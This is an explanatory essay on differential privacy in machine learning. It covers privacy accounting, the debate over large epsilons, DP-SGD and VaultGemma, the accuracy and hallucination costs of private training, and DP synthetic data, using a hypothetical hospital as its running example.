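DP-SGD, which adds noise during model training, behaves much like a single addition of Gaussian noise, because a training run combines many small noisy steps. Gomez and colleagues examined an image classifier trained with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁵. Based on those two values alone, an attacker with a 10% false positive rate could identify more than 99.9% of the examples in the training data. The full curve relating false positives to correct identifications limits the attacker to 61%, and the curve for Gaussian noise with μ = 1.57 matches it almost perfectly.

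(ε, δ) pairs are also hard to compare. Gaussian noise with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Publishers often set δ according to the size of their dataset, so two published epsilons often have different deltas. Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026), in *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, add that a publisher can pick a larger δ to advertise a smaller ε.

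Laplace noise also looked better for a single count partly because the two kinds of noise were compared at the same ε. If both instead have a standard deviation of 1.4, an attacker with a 10% false positive rate catches at most 27% of members under Laplace noise and 28% under Gaussian noise. Laplace noise still protects better against an attacker who needs to be nearly certain. At a 0.1% false positive rate, the attacker catches at most about 0.3% of members under Laplace noise and 0.9% under Gaussian noise.

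### One limit for several attacks

Patients may care less about membership than about whether somebody can find their record, learn their diagnosis or rebuild their X-ray. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, show that all three risks are limited by one curve, which gives the highest true positive rate a membership inference attack can reach at each false positive rate. If an attack would succeed with probability b without the release, its probability of success with the release is at most the true positive rate on the curve at a false positive rate of b.

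If the attack is run on a release made without the patient's record, its guess about her can be no better than a blind guess, so it is right with probability at most b. The attack can also serve as a membership test if we conclude that she was in the data whenever its guess is right. The test's false positive rate is at most b, and its true positive rate is the attack's success rate on the real release, which the trade-off curve limits.

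The last column of the table therefore also gives the highest rate at which an attacker could guess a patient's secret correctly, if they would be right 1% of the time without the release. That limit is 9.2% at μ = 1 and 37% at μ = 2. The re-identification covered here is "singling out", which means finding a description that fits exactly one record. An attacker still needs outside information to attach a name to that record.

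Kulynych and colleagues compared their limit on an attacker's success with older ones, using the state-level data from the 2020 US census. A standard analysis based on ε put the largest possible rise in an attacker's success rate at more than 99 percentage points, a more refined one put it at 73, and theirs put it at 52. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 to classify text as positive or negative, adding enough noise to limit the rise in reconstruction success to 15 points. Their method needed about 20% less noise than the earlier analysis, and accuracy rose from 52%, barely better than guessing, to 70%.

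This improvement comes entirely from better arithmetic. Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues warn in *That which we call private* (2019) that a tighter analysis can reduce the stated ε by orders of magnitude without changing what a given procedure leaks. A hospital that uses the new limit to remove a fifth of its noise will leak somewhat more than before, but it will still meet its privacy target because the old analysis made it add more noise than the target required.

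The hospital could choose its ε by starting from a harm it wants to limit. If it wants no attack's success rate to rise by more than 15 percentage points, whatever the attacker knew beforehand, then μ can be at most about 0.38. For Gaussian noise at δ = 10⁻⁵, this corresponds to an ε of about 1.5.

A publisher could also set the limit for one particular attacker, which usually permits less noise. Kulynych and colleagues describe a "marketer" who knows only how common HIV is in the population and a "journalist" who has looked up a patient's age and other details. They acknowledge that a publisher could deliberately understate the risk by assuming an attacker who knows too little. They recommend the worst-case limit, which avoids this problem, for high-risk releases such as public models.

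### What publishers should report

Gomez and colleagues want μ to replace ε as the main privacy figure for machine learning. Software can compute the trade-off curve of a DP-SGD run in seconds and find the smallest μ that never understates the risk. It can also measure the gap between the curve for that μ and the exact curve, which they call regret. If regret is below 0.01, μ overstates an attacker's greatest advantage (true positive rate minus false positive rate) by at most two percentage points. They found that DP-SGD keeps regret below 0.01 if the noise multiplier is at least 2 and training lasts at least 400 steps.

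Their proposal doesn't suit every procedure. Randomised response fits the Gaussian curve poorly, and a procedure known only by a single (ε, δ) pair with δ above zero may have no finite μ. In those cases they want publishers to report the tightest guarantee available, along with the usual ε.

Another difficulty is that existing advice gives values of ε, not μ. Kulynych and Honkela suggest dividing a recommended pure-DP ε by five to get a cautious μ, so a recommended ε of 1 becomes a μ of 0.2. Dividing by three may be enough if very unlikely events don't matter. Terada and colleagues prefer to keep using ε. They pick a false positive rate and report the pure-DP ε that would allow the same true positive rate. On this measure, the census redistricting data, published with an ε of 19.61, has an ε of about 4.3 at 1% false positives and 2.9 at 5%. The hospital's noisy count, with its nominal ε of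 1, has an ε of about 0.3 at 10%.

Any one of these numbers leaves out a lot. The experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* wanted a privacy label to include the unit of privacy, the mechanism, the training settings, the accuracy and the results of actual attacks, as well as ε and δ. The unit seems the most important of these, because ε, δ and μ all depend on it.

### The dispute over large epsilons

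Kulynych notes in *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* that people who train models generally consider an ε below 10 acceptable. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) objects that some publishers have used values above 50 to keep their data useful. It argues that only ε = 0 makes the two datasets perfectly indistinguishable, so a publisher using any other value must test the release for leaks afterwards. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) cites the inventors of DP, who warn that reasoning about its meaning "becomes unsound when ε is large" and worry about "privacy theatre".

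The first objection is overstated for small values of ε. At ε = 0.5, an attacker who starts with a 50% chance of being right can't get above about 62%, and we know this without running a test. But at ε = 50, the attacker's odds can rise by a factor of up to about 5 × 10²¹, so the limit is useless in practice.

The other side says that this is the wrong attacker to worry about. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, point out that someone who already has a patient's scan learns little from confirming that it was in a training set. They think patients are more afraid that a stranger will rebuild their scan from the model. They trained models from scratch on three medical datasets at various epsilons and compared three attackers:

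- The worst-case attacker has the target image and only has to match it to what the training run reveals.
- The relaxed attacker does not have the target. She has a tool that either rebuilds it perfectly or fails, and she must decide whether the result is real.
- The realistic attacker knows the dimensions of the images but not their contents. She runs the central server in a joint training project between hospitals, and can change the model's design and settings.

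The paper calculates upper limits on success for the first two and runs an attack for the third. In this attack, the malicious server puts two extra layers at the front of the network and trains on one image at a time. Without noise, dividing one part of the resulting gradient by another recovers the image exactly. An image counted as reconstructed if its structural similarity to the original was above 80%.

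The 2023 preprint *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* reports that RadImageNet has over 1.3 million scans and MSD Liver has 131. HAM10000 has about 10,000 photographs of skin lesions, so it is the closest in size to the hospital's collection. The score for RadImageNet and HAM10000 is the correlation between predicted and true labels, and the score for MSD Liver is the overlap between the predicted and true tumour.

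| Dataset | ε | Model's score | Worst-case limit | Relaxed limit | Realistic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet | 8 | 68.8% | 0.04% | 0.01% | 0% |
| | 32 | 70.0% | 13% | 4.0% | 0% |
| | 10¹² | 70.8% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 71.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HAM10000 | 8 | 37.5% | 1.2% | 0.04% | 0% |
| | 20 | 42.8% | 22% | 0.8% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 52.0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 51.7% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
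| MSD Liver (tumours) | 8 | 3.0% | 18% | 3.7% | 0% |
| | 20 | 5.6% | 74% | 27% | 0% |
| | 10⁹ | 29.7% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| | No DP | 28.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An ε of a billion stopped the attack and barely reduced accuracy. Ziller and colleagues conclude that training on sensitive data without any DP is negligent. With the smallest dataset, the model could find tumours only with an enormous ε.

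At an epsilon of a billion, however, DP no longer proves any protection. Under pure DP, an attack that would succeed with probability b without the release can succeed with probability at most b·e^ε. Suppose an attacker thought every possible 224 by 224 greyscale image equally likely. At 8 bits per pixel, her chance of guessing an X-ray exactly would be 2^(−401,408), and the limit would stay below 1 until ε reached about 278,000. Chest X-rays look alike and an attacker would settle for a close copy, so the real threshold is far lower. The limit can therefore explain why large epsilons can rule out exact copies, but not why there was protection at 10⁹. There, the noise ruined one particular attack, which relied on dividing clean gradients.

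Ziller and colleagues admit that future attacks might come closer to the theoretical limits, and warn against treating their results as permission to use any ε. Their guarantee also applies to each image rather than each patient, and some RadImageNet patients contributed several. But the attacking server in their study had far more power than someone who downloads a finished model. Even without DP, it could reconstruct fewer than 5% of the RadImageNet dataset at the normal batch size of 3,328 images.

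*Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) shows how much the success of a reconstruction attack depends on what the attacker already knows. The attacker in the paper saw the noisy gradient from every training step and knew every training image but one. With no prior knowledge of that image, the attacker began to reconstruct handwritten digits well only at an ε between 100 and 1,000, and small colour photographs only between 1,000 and 10,000. An earlier attack that used only the finished model failed at every reasonable DP setting.

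They then gave the attacker a shortlist of ten images, one of which was the target. She worked out the gradient that each candidate would have produced, compared it with the noisy gradients and picked the best match. Guessing blindly would succeed 10% of the time. At ε = 4 over 100 training steps, she succeeded about 15% of the time when each step used 1% of the data, against a proven limit of about 20%. When each step used 99% of the data, she succeeded about 32% of the time, against a limit of about 35%. Both runs had the same ε and δ, so a publisher could not have told from those values alone which was safer. Because the attack comes so close to the limit, a cleverer attacker could do little better, an assurance that ε = 10⁹ does not provide.

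Many secrets have only a short list of possible values. Hayes and colleagues give the example of an attacker who wants only the four digits on the number plate in a car photograph, which leaves 10,000 candidates, and a diagnosis may have just two. An employer who wants to know whether an applicant has a tumour doesn't need a picture of the applicant's chest, so failing to reconstruct the picture doesn't show that the diagnosis is safe.

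Later work tries to describe attackers between these extremes. *Attaxonomy* (2024) argues that the standard DP attacker is often far too strong to guide real choices of ε. It classifies weaker attackers, using the Israeli health ministry's release of birth data as a case study. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) calculates how much protection remains when the attacker is unsure what else is in the dataset. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) gives a procedure for computing a reconstruction limit for a particular DP-SGD run, or the noise needed to meet a target limit. Such limits are only as reliable as their assumptions about the attacker. For that reason, *Generalised Likelihood Ratio Testing Adversaries through the Differential Privacy Lens* (2022), which studies a slightly weakened attacker, asks publishers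 to report the figures for that attacker alongside the worst-case ones.

So the critics of large epsilons are thinking of an informed attacker who wants a single fact, and the defenders of a stranger trying to rebuild a whole image. Both threats are real. Confirming that a record was in the training data is harmless for most X-rays, but in the genetic studies that Homer and colleagues attacked, confirming that someone had taken part revealed that they had a disease. If the hospital could get a usable model only at ε = 20, it would do better to train with that much noise than with none. It could tell patients that known attacks are unlikely to recover their X-rays, but not that DP keeps their diagnoses secret.

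## Publishing a model trained with differential privacy

Suppose the hospital trains a diagnostic model on its X-rays and wants to publish the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. Nobody knows how much one X-ray can change the finished weights of a large neural network, so the hospital can't know how much noise to add to them. DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) instead adds noise during training, where the effect of one X-ray is easy to limit.

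### One training step

In ordinary training, software repeatedly takes a batch of examples, works out how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors on them, and makes a small change in that direction. The gradient is the list of numbers, one per weight, that gives this direction. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, set out the standard private version, which Abadi and colleagues introduced in 2016:

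1. Draw a batch at random, including each example with the same small probability.
2. Compute a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
3. Clip each gradient: if its length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit C, scale it down to length C.
4. Add up the clipped gradients, then add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σC to every entry of the total.
5. Divide by the batch size B and use the result to update the weights.

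The noisy gradient is therefore

(1/B) · (sum of clipped gradients + Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC)

Clipping ensures that adding or removing one X-ray changes the sum by at most C, so the L2 sensitivity is C and step 4 is an ordinary use of the Gaussian mechanism. The noise multiplier σ is the size of the noise relative to that sensitivity. Updating the weights is post-processing. A privacy accountant then adds up the losses from all the steps to get the total ε and δ.

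The accountant also reports a lower ε because the batches are sampled at random. An X-ray that isn't in a batch can't affect that training step, and the attacker doesn't know which batches it was in. How much lower ε can be depends on how the software draws the batches. Ertan and van Dijk (2026) point out in *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy–Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* that most practical implementations shuffle the dataset and cut it into batches, then report the ε that independent sampling would have given. Shuffling can give a weaker guarantee, so the true ε may be higher than the published one. Anyone judging somebody else's model therefore needs to know how its batches were drawn.

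Computing a gradient for every example is also slow. According to Bao and Bindschaedler, one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long as usual.

### Why the batches have to be large

The noise in step 4 doesn't depend on the batch size, so it is smaller relative to the summed gradients when the batch is larger. Suppose the hospital trains a small model with a million weights, using σ = 1 and batches of 1,000 X-rays. The noise has a typical length of C times the square root of a million, or 1,000C. The sum of the clipped gradients is always shorter than 1,000C, because they never all point the same way. Most of each update is therefore noise, but the model can still learn something because the noise is spread thinly over a million directions.

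Without DP, a few training steps with large batches work about as well as many steps with small ones, up to a point. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains that this equivalence breaks down under DP because every extra step adds its own noise.

Larger batches also use each X-ray more often, which requires a larger σ for the same ε. While batches are a tiny fraction of the dataset, σ hardly has to rise and the hospital keeps nearly all the benefit. As batches grow, σ eventually has to rise almost as fast as the batch size, and further increases stop helping. McKenna and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that this happens at a batch size of roughly N√(ε/T), for N examples and T steps. For 20,000 X-rays, an ε of 1 and 400 steps, that is about 1,000. The hospital is already near that limit, so larger batches won't be enough and it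 needs X-rays from more patients.

### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, which has a billion weights, on far more data. The dataset had 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens. *VaultGemma* reports an expected batch size of 517,989 sequences, so each sequence had about a one in 24,500 chance of entering any given batch. Over 100,000 steps, the model processed about 53 trillion tokens, using each sequence about four times on average.

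With a noise multiplier of 0.614 and a billion weights, the noise in each step had a length of about 19,400C, while the clipped gradients could add up to 518,000C. That ratio is much better than the hospital's, even though VaultGemma has a thousand times as many weights. By the rule of thumb, the turning point for VaultGemma is a batch of around 57 million, so Google could have reduced the noise a lot further by paying for the computing that larger batches need.

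Training already used a lot of computing power. For every update, 2,048 chips each processed four sequences at a time, 64 times over. This left room for 524,288 sequences, slightly more than the expected batch, because random sampling produces batches of varying size. The software pads smaller batches and truncates larger ones. Google's privacy accounting allows for this, so its ε doesn't have the shuffling problem.

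The resulting guarantee, an ε of at most 2 per sequence, is a little weaker than it looks, for two reasons. First, this ε compares training on a sequence with training on a blank in its place, so the ε for replacing one sequence with another could be up to twice as large. Second, δ is slightly above one divided by the number of sequences, rather than far below it. This matters less with Gaussian noise, because the same noise also guarantees a much smaller δ at a slightly larger ε.

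The table compares VaultGemma's scores with those of two models trained without DP. One is Gemma 3 1B, a later Google model of about the same size. The other is the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

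Google concludes that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier. This seems fair for ARC-Easy but generous for HellaSwag, where VaultGemma scores well below GPT-2. DP accounts for only part of the gap with Gemma 3, because Gemma 3 used a newer training recipe, while VaultGemma used Gemma 2's data and recipe.

Google also tested whether VaultGemma had memorised its training data. It took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each, and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% changed. VaultGemma reproduced none of its samples, while every earlier Gemma model reproduced a detectable share of its own.

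This is good evidence that the model rarely reproduces its training text. Low ability can't fully explain the result, since GPT-2 gets similar scores and memorised a real person's phone number. But finding nothing in a million samples can't rule out a rate of up to about three in a million, which would be some 38,000 of the 12.7 billion sequences. The test also checks only for long passages, so it would miss someone's diagnosis if the model had learned it and reworded it.

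VaultGemma still seems to be the largest open model trained from scratch with DP. Later work has mostly added DP during fine-tuning. For example, Sinha's 2026 talk *Private Tuning of LLMs in Practice* covers adapting Gemma models with the software behind VaultGemma, and *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) covers code completion.

### Trading data, computing and privacy

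Developers use scaling laws, formulas fitted to many small training runs, to predict how well a larger model will do and how best to use a given amount of computing power. McKenna and colleagues worked out such laws for training with DP. They trained versions of BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, ranging from 4.5 million to 778 million parameters, at 18 levels of noise. They used accounting software to calculate which combinations of ε, dataset size and batch size would produce each level of noise.

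"Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models" found that private models should be much smaller than ordinary ones and train for much longer. With a budget of 10²² arithmetic operations, the best size was about 100 million parameters, against about 10 billion without DP. The usual advice for training without DP is to use 20 tokens per parameter. For an ε between 1 and 10, the paper found that a good ratio was typically between 1,000 and 100,000. VaultGemma was trained on about 53,000 tokens per parameter.

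More computing also eventually helps little. With data from 100 million people and an ε of 1, there was little to gain beyond about 10²⁰ operations, enough to train a model with 114 million parameters. To improve the model further, a developer needs data from more people or has to accept a larger ε. Increasing computing, data or ε alone has diminishing returns, but increasing all three together keeps reducing the noise.

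McKenna and colleagues suggest using data from a billion people, an ε of about 10 and about 10²³ operations to train a billion-parameter model well. VaultGemma used about three times as much computing and a stricter ε, but it had over 12 billion sequences to learn from. Its guarantee covers sequences, not people, which is why each sequence could count as a separate contributor. Few publishers with sensitive data could get data from a billion people.

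The settings recommended by the laws needed between a fifth and a hundredth of the computation of some natural alternatives, at similar accuracy and privacy. Google refined the method for VaultGemma and predicted the final training loss (the model's average error) to within 1%. A publisher who can predict good settings also needs fewer trial runs on the private data, each of which, if properly accounted for, uses up some of the privacy budget.

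Training BERT is very different from training a model on X-rays, so the hospital shouldn't reuse the exact ratios. But part of the analysis concerns only the privacy accounting, which works the same way for images. With 20,000 patients and a small ε, a bigger model or more compute would help the hospital little, while pooling data with ten similar hospitals could help a great deal.

### False statements

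A language model that scores low on trivia might admit that it doesn't know an answer, or it might make one up. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training with DP leads models to make more false statements.

They fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data stops in 2020, on 20,355 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen. These included 124 articles on AI topics such as DeepSeek and 231 on science, all from after the cutoff. They chose AI articles that overlapped so that a DP model could learn about DeepSeek from several articles instead of memorising one. The unit of privacy was a 512-token sequence. They then gave the model a title, had it write the article, and used another language model to split the result into claims and check each one against the real article.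 The table gives the average percentage of claims that the real article supported.

| Model | AI articles | Science articles |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Fine-tuned without DP | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Fine-tuned at ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Human judges, five computer science students who rated claims from 30 of the AI topics, broadly agreed. In the better articles, they judged 51% of claims correct without DP and 43% at ε = 16. The share of claims that the source article supported fell further, from 54% to 32%.

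Ramesh and colleagues conclude that DP increases false statements, and their DP models did make more of them than the model with ordinary fine-tuning. But they graded the models on articles from the fine-tuning data, so the ordinary model scored better for memorising those articles, which DP is partly meant to prevent. Compared with the model before fine-tuning, the DP models were slightly better on science and about the same on AI, where they accept that the small drop at ε = 8 could be chance. They found that DP fine-tuning didn't disturb the model's existing knowledge. The results therefore suggest that DP stopped the model from learning most of the new facts and that it made false statements about as often as before fine-tuning.

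That is still a serious problem for a publisher, because the fine-tuned model writes fluently about new topics and a reader can't tell which facts it failed to learn. Perplexity, the usual measure of success, doesn't help identify them. It measures how well a model predicts text, and it was often better for the DP model on the same topics where its facts were worse. If the hospital fine-tuned a model to draft discharge summaries, it would need to check their facts separately.

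Training with DP from the start had a larger effect. On the science topics, about 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims had support, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B. That was close to GPT-2's 39.1%, even though VaultGemma had probably seen the articles on those topics in training and GPT-2 was released before they were written.

Ramesh and colleagues think part of the explanation is that DP spreads a model's next-word probabilities over more words, including wrong ones. In a small artificial model where they knew every true fact, adding more noise steadily increased the share of false statements.

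They also measured how often a fact has to appear before a model learns it. They invented facts, such as the capital of a fictional country, and trained GPT-2 on them for 15 passes through the data. Without DP, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in total. At ε = 13 or below, the model didn't learn facts that appeared 60 times per pass.

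### Fine-tuning and medical images

Ramesh and colleagues tested their models on new facts, which are about the hardest thing for a DP model to learn. A general skill, such as recognising pneumonia, should be easier because thousands of X-rays show the same pattern.

*Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two medical collections. CheXpert has 224,316 chest X-rays labeled for five conditions, and EyePACS has about 35,000 training photographs of retinas graded for damage from diabetes. The scores below are AUCs. For a single condition, an AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random image with the condition above a random image without it, so guessing scores 50%. The first two rows for each collection use the same type of network, and the "best published" rows are other researchers' models.

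| Images and training | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | No DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, from scratch | 76.9 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained on public images | 78.5 | 82.6 | 87.6 |
| Chest X-rays, best published | 86.3 | 89.2 | 93.7 |
| Retinas, from scratch | 55.5 | 57.7 | 62.0 |
| Retinas, pretrained on public images | 69.3 | 80.8 | 83.6 |
| Retinas, best published | – | – | 95.1 |

The best private results for chest X-rays come from Berrada and colleagues' pretrained model and are good enough to be useful. But those results are on CheXpert, which has over ten times as many images as the hospital, from 64,540 patients. The guarantee also covers only one image, and the average patient has about 3.5, so an ε of 8 per image is about 28 for that patient.

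The measured accuracy loss from DP also depends heavily on which models are compared. Mokhtari and colleagues tested a small network on top of hand-designed image filters, with no public data. It scored 79.7% with DP at ε = 8 and 80.7% without DP, a difference of one point. But a hospital that didn't need DP wouldn't choose that network, because the best one scores 93.7%. A publisher reporting the accuracy loss from DP should compare the private model with the best non-private alternative, as well as with the same model trained without noise.

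Mokhtari and colleagues also found that techniques that work on standard benchmarks don't always help on medical images. An earlier team had raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 50.8% to 79.7% with a series of adjustments, including very large batches and training on several altered copies of each image at once. The altered copies generally helped on chest X-rays but not on retinal images, and larger batches showed much the same pattern.

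For text, the hospital could also consider methods without a formal privacy guarantee. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) compares several ways to fine-tune models on hospital discharge summaries so that they don't repeat patients' names. Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour some responses over others, gave the highest accuracy but was less effective at preventing leaks. It also isn't guaranteed to withstand attacks that nobody has tried yet.

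### Who loses the most accuracy

An average score can hide large differences between patients. Suppose that 5,000 of the hospital's 20,000 patients have a common disease and 200 have a rare one. A batch of 1,000 X-rays will contain about 250 showing the common disease and 10 showing the rare one. Since each gradient has a length of at most C, the gradients from the common cases can total up to 250C in the direction that helps the model recognize that disease, while those from the rare cases can total only 10C in theirs. The noise has the same standard deviation, σC, in every direction.

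Clipping can widen the difference in accuracy between common and rare cases. Once a model has learned the common cases, their gradients are small and clipping hardly affects them. Rare cases are more likely to be ones the model still gets wrong, and those have large gradients, which clipping shrinks the most.

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* (2019), Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov trained a model with DP to classify gender from photographs. It was much less accurate for Black faces than for white ones, and the gap was larger than for a model trained without DP.

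In a hospital, the small groups might be patients with rare diseases, children, or members of an ethnic minority. These patients may benefit least from the published model, and they are often the easiest to identify from other releases. The hospital should therefore measure accuracy separately for each group before publishing. If it also wants to publish the accuracy figures, and the test patients' data is private too, it should add noise to the figures. Relative to the number of patients, the noise will be largest for the smallest groups.

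### How much of the gap is inherent

Some of the loss in accuracy follows from the definition of differential privacy. A model with a small ε can't learn to recognise a disease from the only patient who has it. A better algorithm won't change this, and having ten patients helps little if ε is small enough.

The definition explains much less about patterns that recur. In the experiment with fictional facts, group privacy gives 60 copies of a fact a combined ε of 780 when ε is 13. A limit that loose rules out almost nothing, but the model still failed to learn the fact because of the noise in that particular training run. The run used only five facts at each of six frequencies. VaultGemma learned the answers to some trivia questions despite a much stricter ε, because it trained on billions of sequences in very large batches.

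Ertan and van Dijk prove a limit on DP-SGD itself. If training makes one pass through shuffled data in M steps, with M at least 20, then either the noise multiplier is at least 1/√(2 ln M) or the best attacker's true positive rate can exceed her false positive rate by more than 40 percentage points. Ruling out such an advantage requires a noise multiplier of at least 0.41 with 20 steps, and still 0.16 with a billion. A similar limit holds for independently sampled batches. In their experiments, this much noise already reduced accuracy considerably.

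But the theorem can't explain VaultGemma's low scores, because Google used nearly three times as much noise as the theorem requires. The minimum for one pass through VaultGemma's data, about 24,500 steps, is 0.22. Like the standard accounting, the theorem also assumes an attacker who sees the noisy gradient from every step. Ertan and van Dijk attribute the limit to this assumption rather than to the algorithm. A hospital that publishes only the finished model reveals much less, so a proof that took this into account might justify adding less noise. For now, the hospital has to add enough noise to protect against an attacker who sees every step.

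Engineering has already closed part of the gap. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao et al., 2026) describes a new training system for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, whose word predictions come from a model trained on users' typing. In the old system, phones computed the gradients, and Google had to use whichever phones were charging and on WiFi. In the new one, phones upload encrypted data once, and secure servers then choose when to use each phone's data. This let Google reduce the maximum number of times it used any one phone's data from 8 to 3 over 5,000 rounds of training, and space those uses further apart.

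The best new model reduced the privacy loss from 0.641 to 0.215 in zCDP, or from an ε of about 8.3 to 4.7 at a δ of one in ten billion. Google compared models on groups of 3.5 million phones each and found no significant change in typing speed or in how often people corrected the models' suggestions. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The secure servers also let outsiders inspect the training program and check that it adds the noise Google claims, which nobody can do by looking at a finished model. So far, Google has used the system only for models of up to 10 million parameters, a hundredth the size of VaultGemma.

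Other improvements are less certain. *Efficient Differentially Private Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses software that learns how much to clip and how much noise to add during training, and reports 5.6% better results on average with 71% fewer training steps. In *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (2026), Koloskova and colleagues tried a newer method of updating the weights and found mostly small gains over DP-SGD. Bao and Bindschaedler repeated 11 published improvements and got results consistent with all the original papers, but only 7 were fully effective when they changed the dataset or the type of model. The evidence for some of the others came from a single training run, which is risky because the noise alone can make one run look better than another.

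Most of the gap on common patterns therefore seems to come from a shortage of data, computing and good engineering, and it should keep shrinking for companies with billions of records. The hospital can't count on the same progress. It can start from a public model and copy the best settings, but it has only 20,000 patients, and even a much better algorithm would have little data on the 200 with the rare disease.

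## Publishing synthetic records

Outside researchers may need records rather than the hospital's diagnostic model, so that they can train their own model or study something the hospital never thought of. McKenna, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *AIM*, point out that synthetic records fit any workflow designed for the real data. If the hospital builds its generator with DP, it can publish any number of synthetic records without further privacy loss, because drawing them is post-processing.

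The guarantee comes from the noise added when building the generator, not from the records being artificial. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) repeatedly trained CTGAN, a popular generator, without DP on records from Adult, a widely used sample of US census data. Only one person in Adult has "Holland-Netherlands" as their native country. Someone from the Netherlands appeared in 92% of the synthetic datasets when that person was in the training data and in none when the person was left out, so a single synthetic Dutch person was enough to show that the real one was in the data.

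### Select, measure, generate

The most successful DP methods for tables work from counts. They choose which combinations of columns to count (select), add noise to the counts (measure), and then produce records that match the noisy counts (generate). A table of counts for some of the columns is called a marginal. For example, a two-way marginal of age and diagnosis gives the number of patients with each combination. Each patient falls into exactly one cell, so counting every cell loses no more privacy than counting one.

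*Winning the NIST Contest* (2021) introduces MST, a version of the method that won a NIST competition. MST counts each column alone, then counts the most strongly related pairs of columns, using just enough to link all the columns. It picks all the pairs before counting any of them. In a table with 20 columns, MST counts 19 of the 190 possible pairs.

AIM instead picks one combination of columns at a time, based on what its current model gets most wrong. The publisher first gives it a list of the combinations that users care about. Suppose one ward has 100 patients and a table with two columns, smoking and pneumonia, and the noise on each count has a standard deviation of 2.

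| | True count | Guess from single columns | Noisy count | Fitted count | Synthetic records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers with pneumonia | 18 | 10 | 20 | 19.92 | 20 |
| Smokers without | 22 | 31 | 21 | 21.25 | 21 |
| Non-smokers with pneumonia | 7 | 14 | 4 | 4.25 | 4 |
| Non-smokers without | 53 | 45 | 54 | 54.58 | 55 |

AIM first counts the values in each column separately. Suppose the noisy results are 41 smokers and 59 non-smokers, and 24 patients with pneumonia and 76 without. These counts don't show whether smoking and pneumonia are related, so AIM treats them as independent and estimates that 24% of the 41 smokers, or about 10, have pneumonia.

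AIM chooses what to count next by comparing the error in its current guess with the error that noise would add. The guesses in the table are off by 32 in total. Noise on four cells would add an expected error of 4 × 2 × √(2/π), or about 6.4, so the pair is worth counting. If the noise had a standard deviation of 12, the expected error would be about 38, and keeping the guess would be better. In a table with more columns, AIM would score many combinations this way and pick one at random, strongly favoring those with higher scores. The choice has to be random because the scores depend on private data. By default, AIM uses 10% of its privacy budget for choosing and 90% for counting.

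The four noisy counts add up to 99 and disagree slightly with the single-column counts. AIM therefore finds the counts closest to all eight noisy numbers, measured by squared error, with the total taken as 100. The fitted column shows the result. Because these counts include fractions, AIM first creates 19, 21, 4 and 54 records of the four kinds. It then assigns the last two records at random, favouring the kinds with the largest leftover fractions.

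Not counting the privacy loss from choosing, this gives each patient an ε of about 3.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The synthetic data gets the main finding right, with pneumonia in 49% of smokers, compared with 45% in the real data. But it shows pneumonia in only 7% of non-smokers, compared with 12% in the real data, because noise that hardly affects a count of 53 can nearly halve a count of 7. In a table of all 20,000 patients, the same noise would be too small to notice.

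In McKenna and colleagues' experiments, AIM, a method based on marginals, reduced error by a factor of 1.6 on average compared with the next best method. *PRISMA* (2026) uses AIM to generate synthetic car data because it did best in the TABBENCH benchmark. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) also reports that recent benchmarks consistently favour methods based on marginals over neural networks trained with DP. But marginal-based methods can do worse when many columns are numeric, as *DP-2Stage* (2024) found on airline data.

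Language models haven't clearly outperformed AIM either. *CoRTeC* (2026) tested a new approach on 1,000 records from NHANES, a US health survey. When an open language model generated the synthetic records, they matched the real data on pairs of columns less accurately than AIM's did. Classifiers trained on the two kinds of synthetic data performed about equally well.
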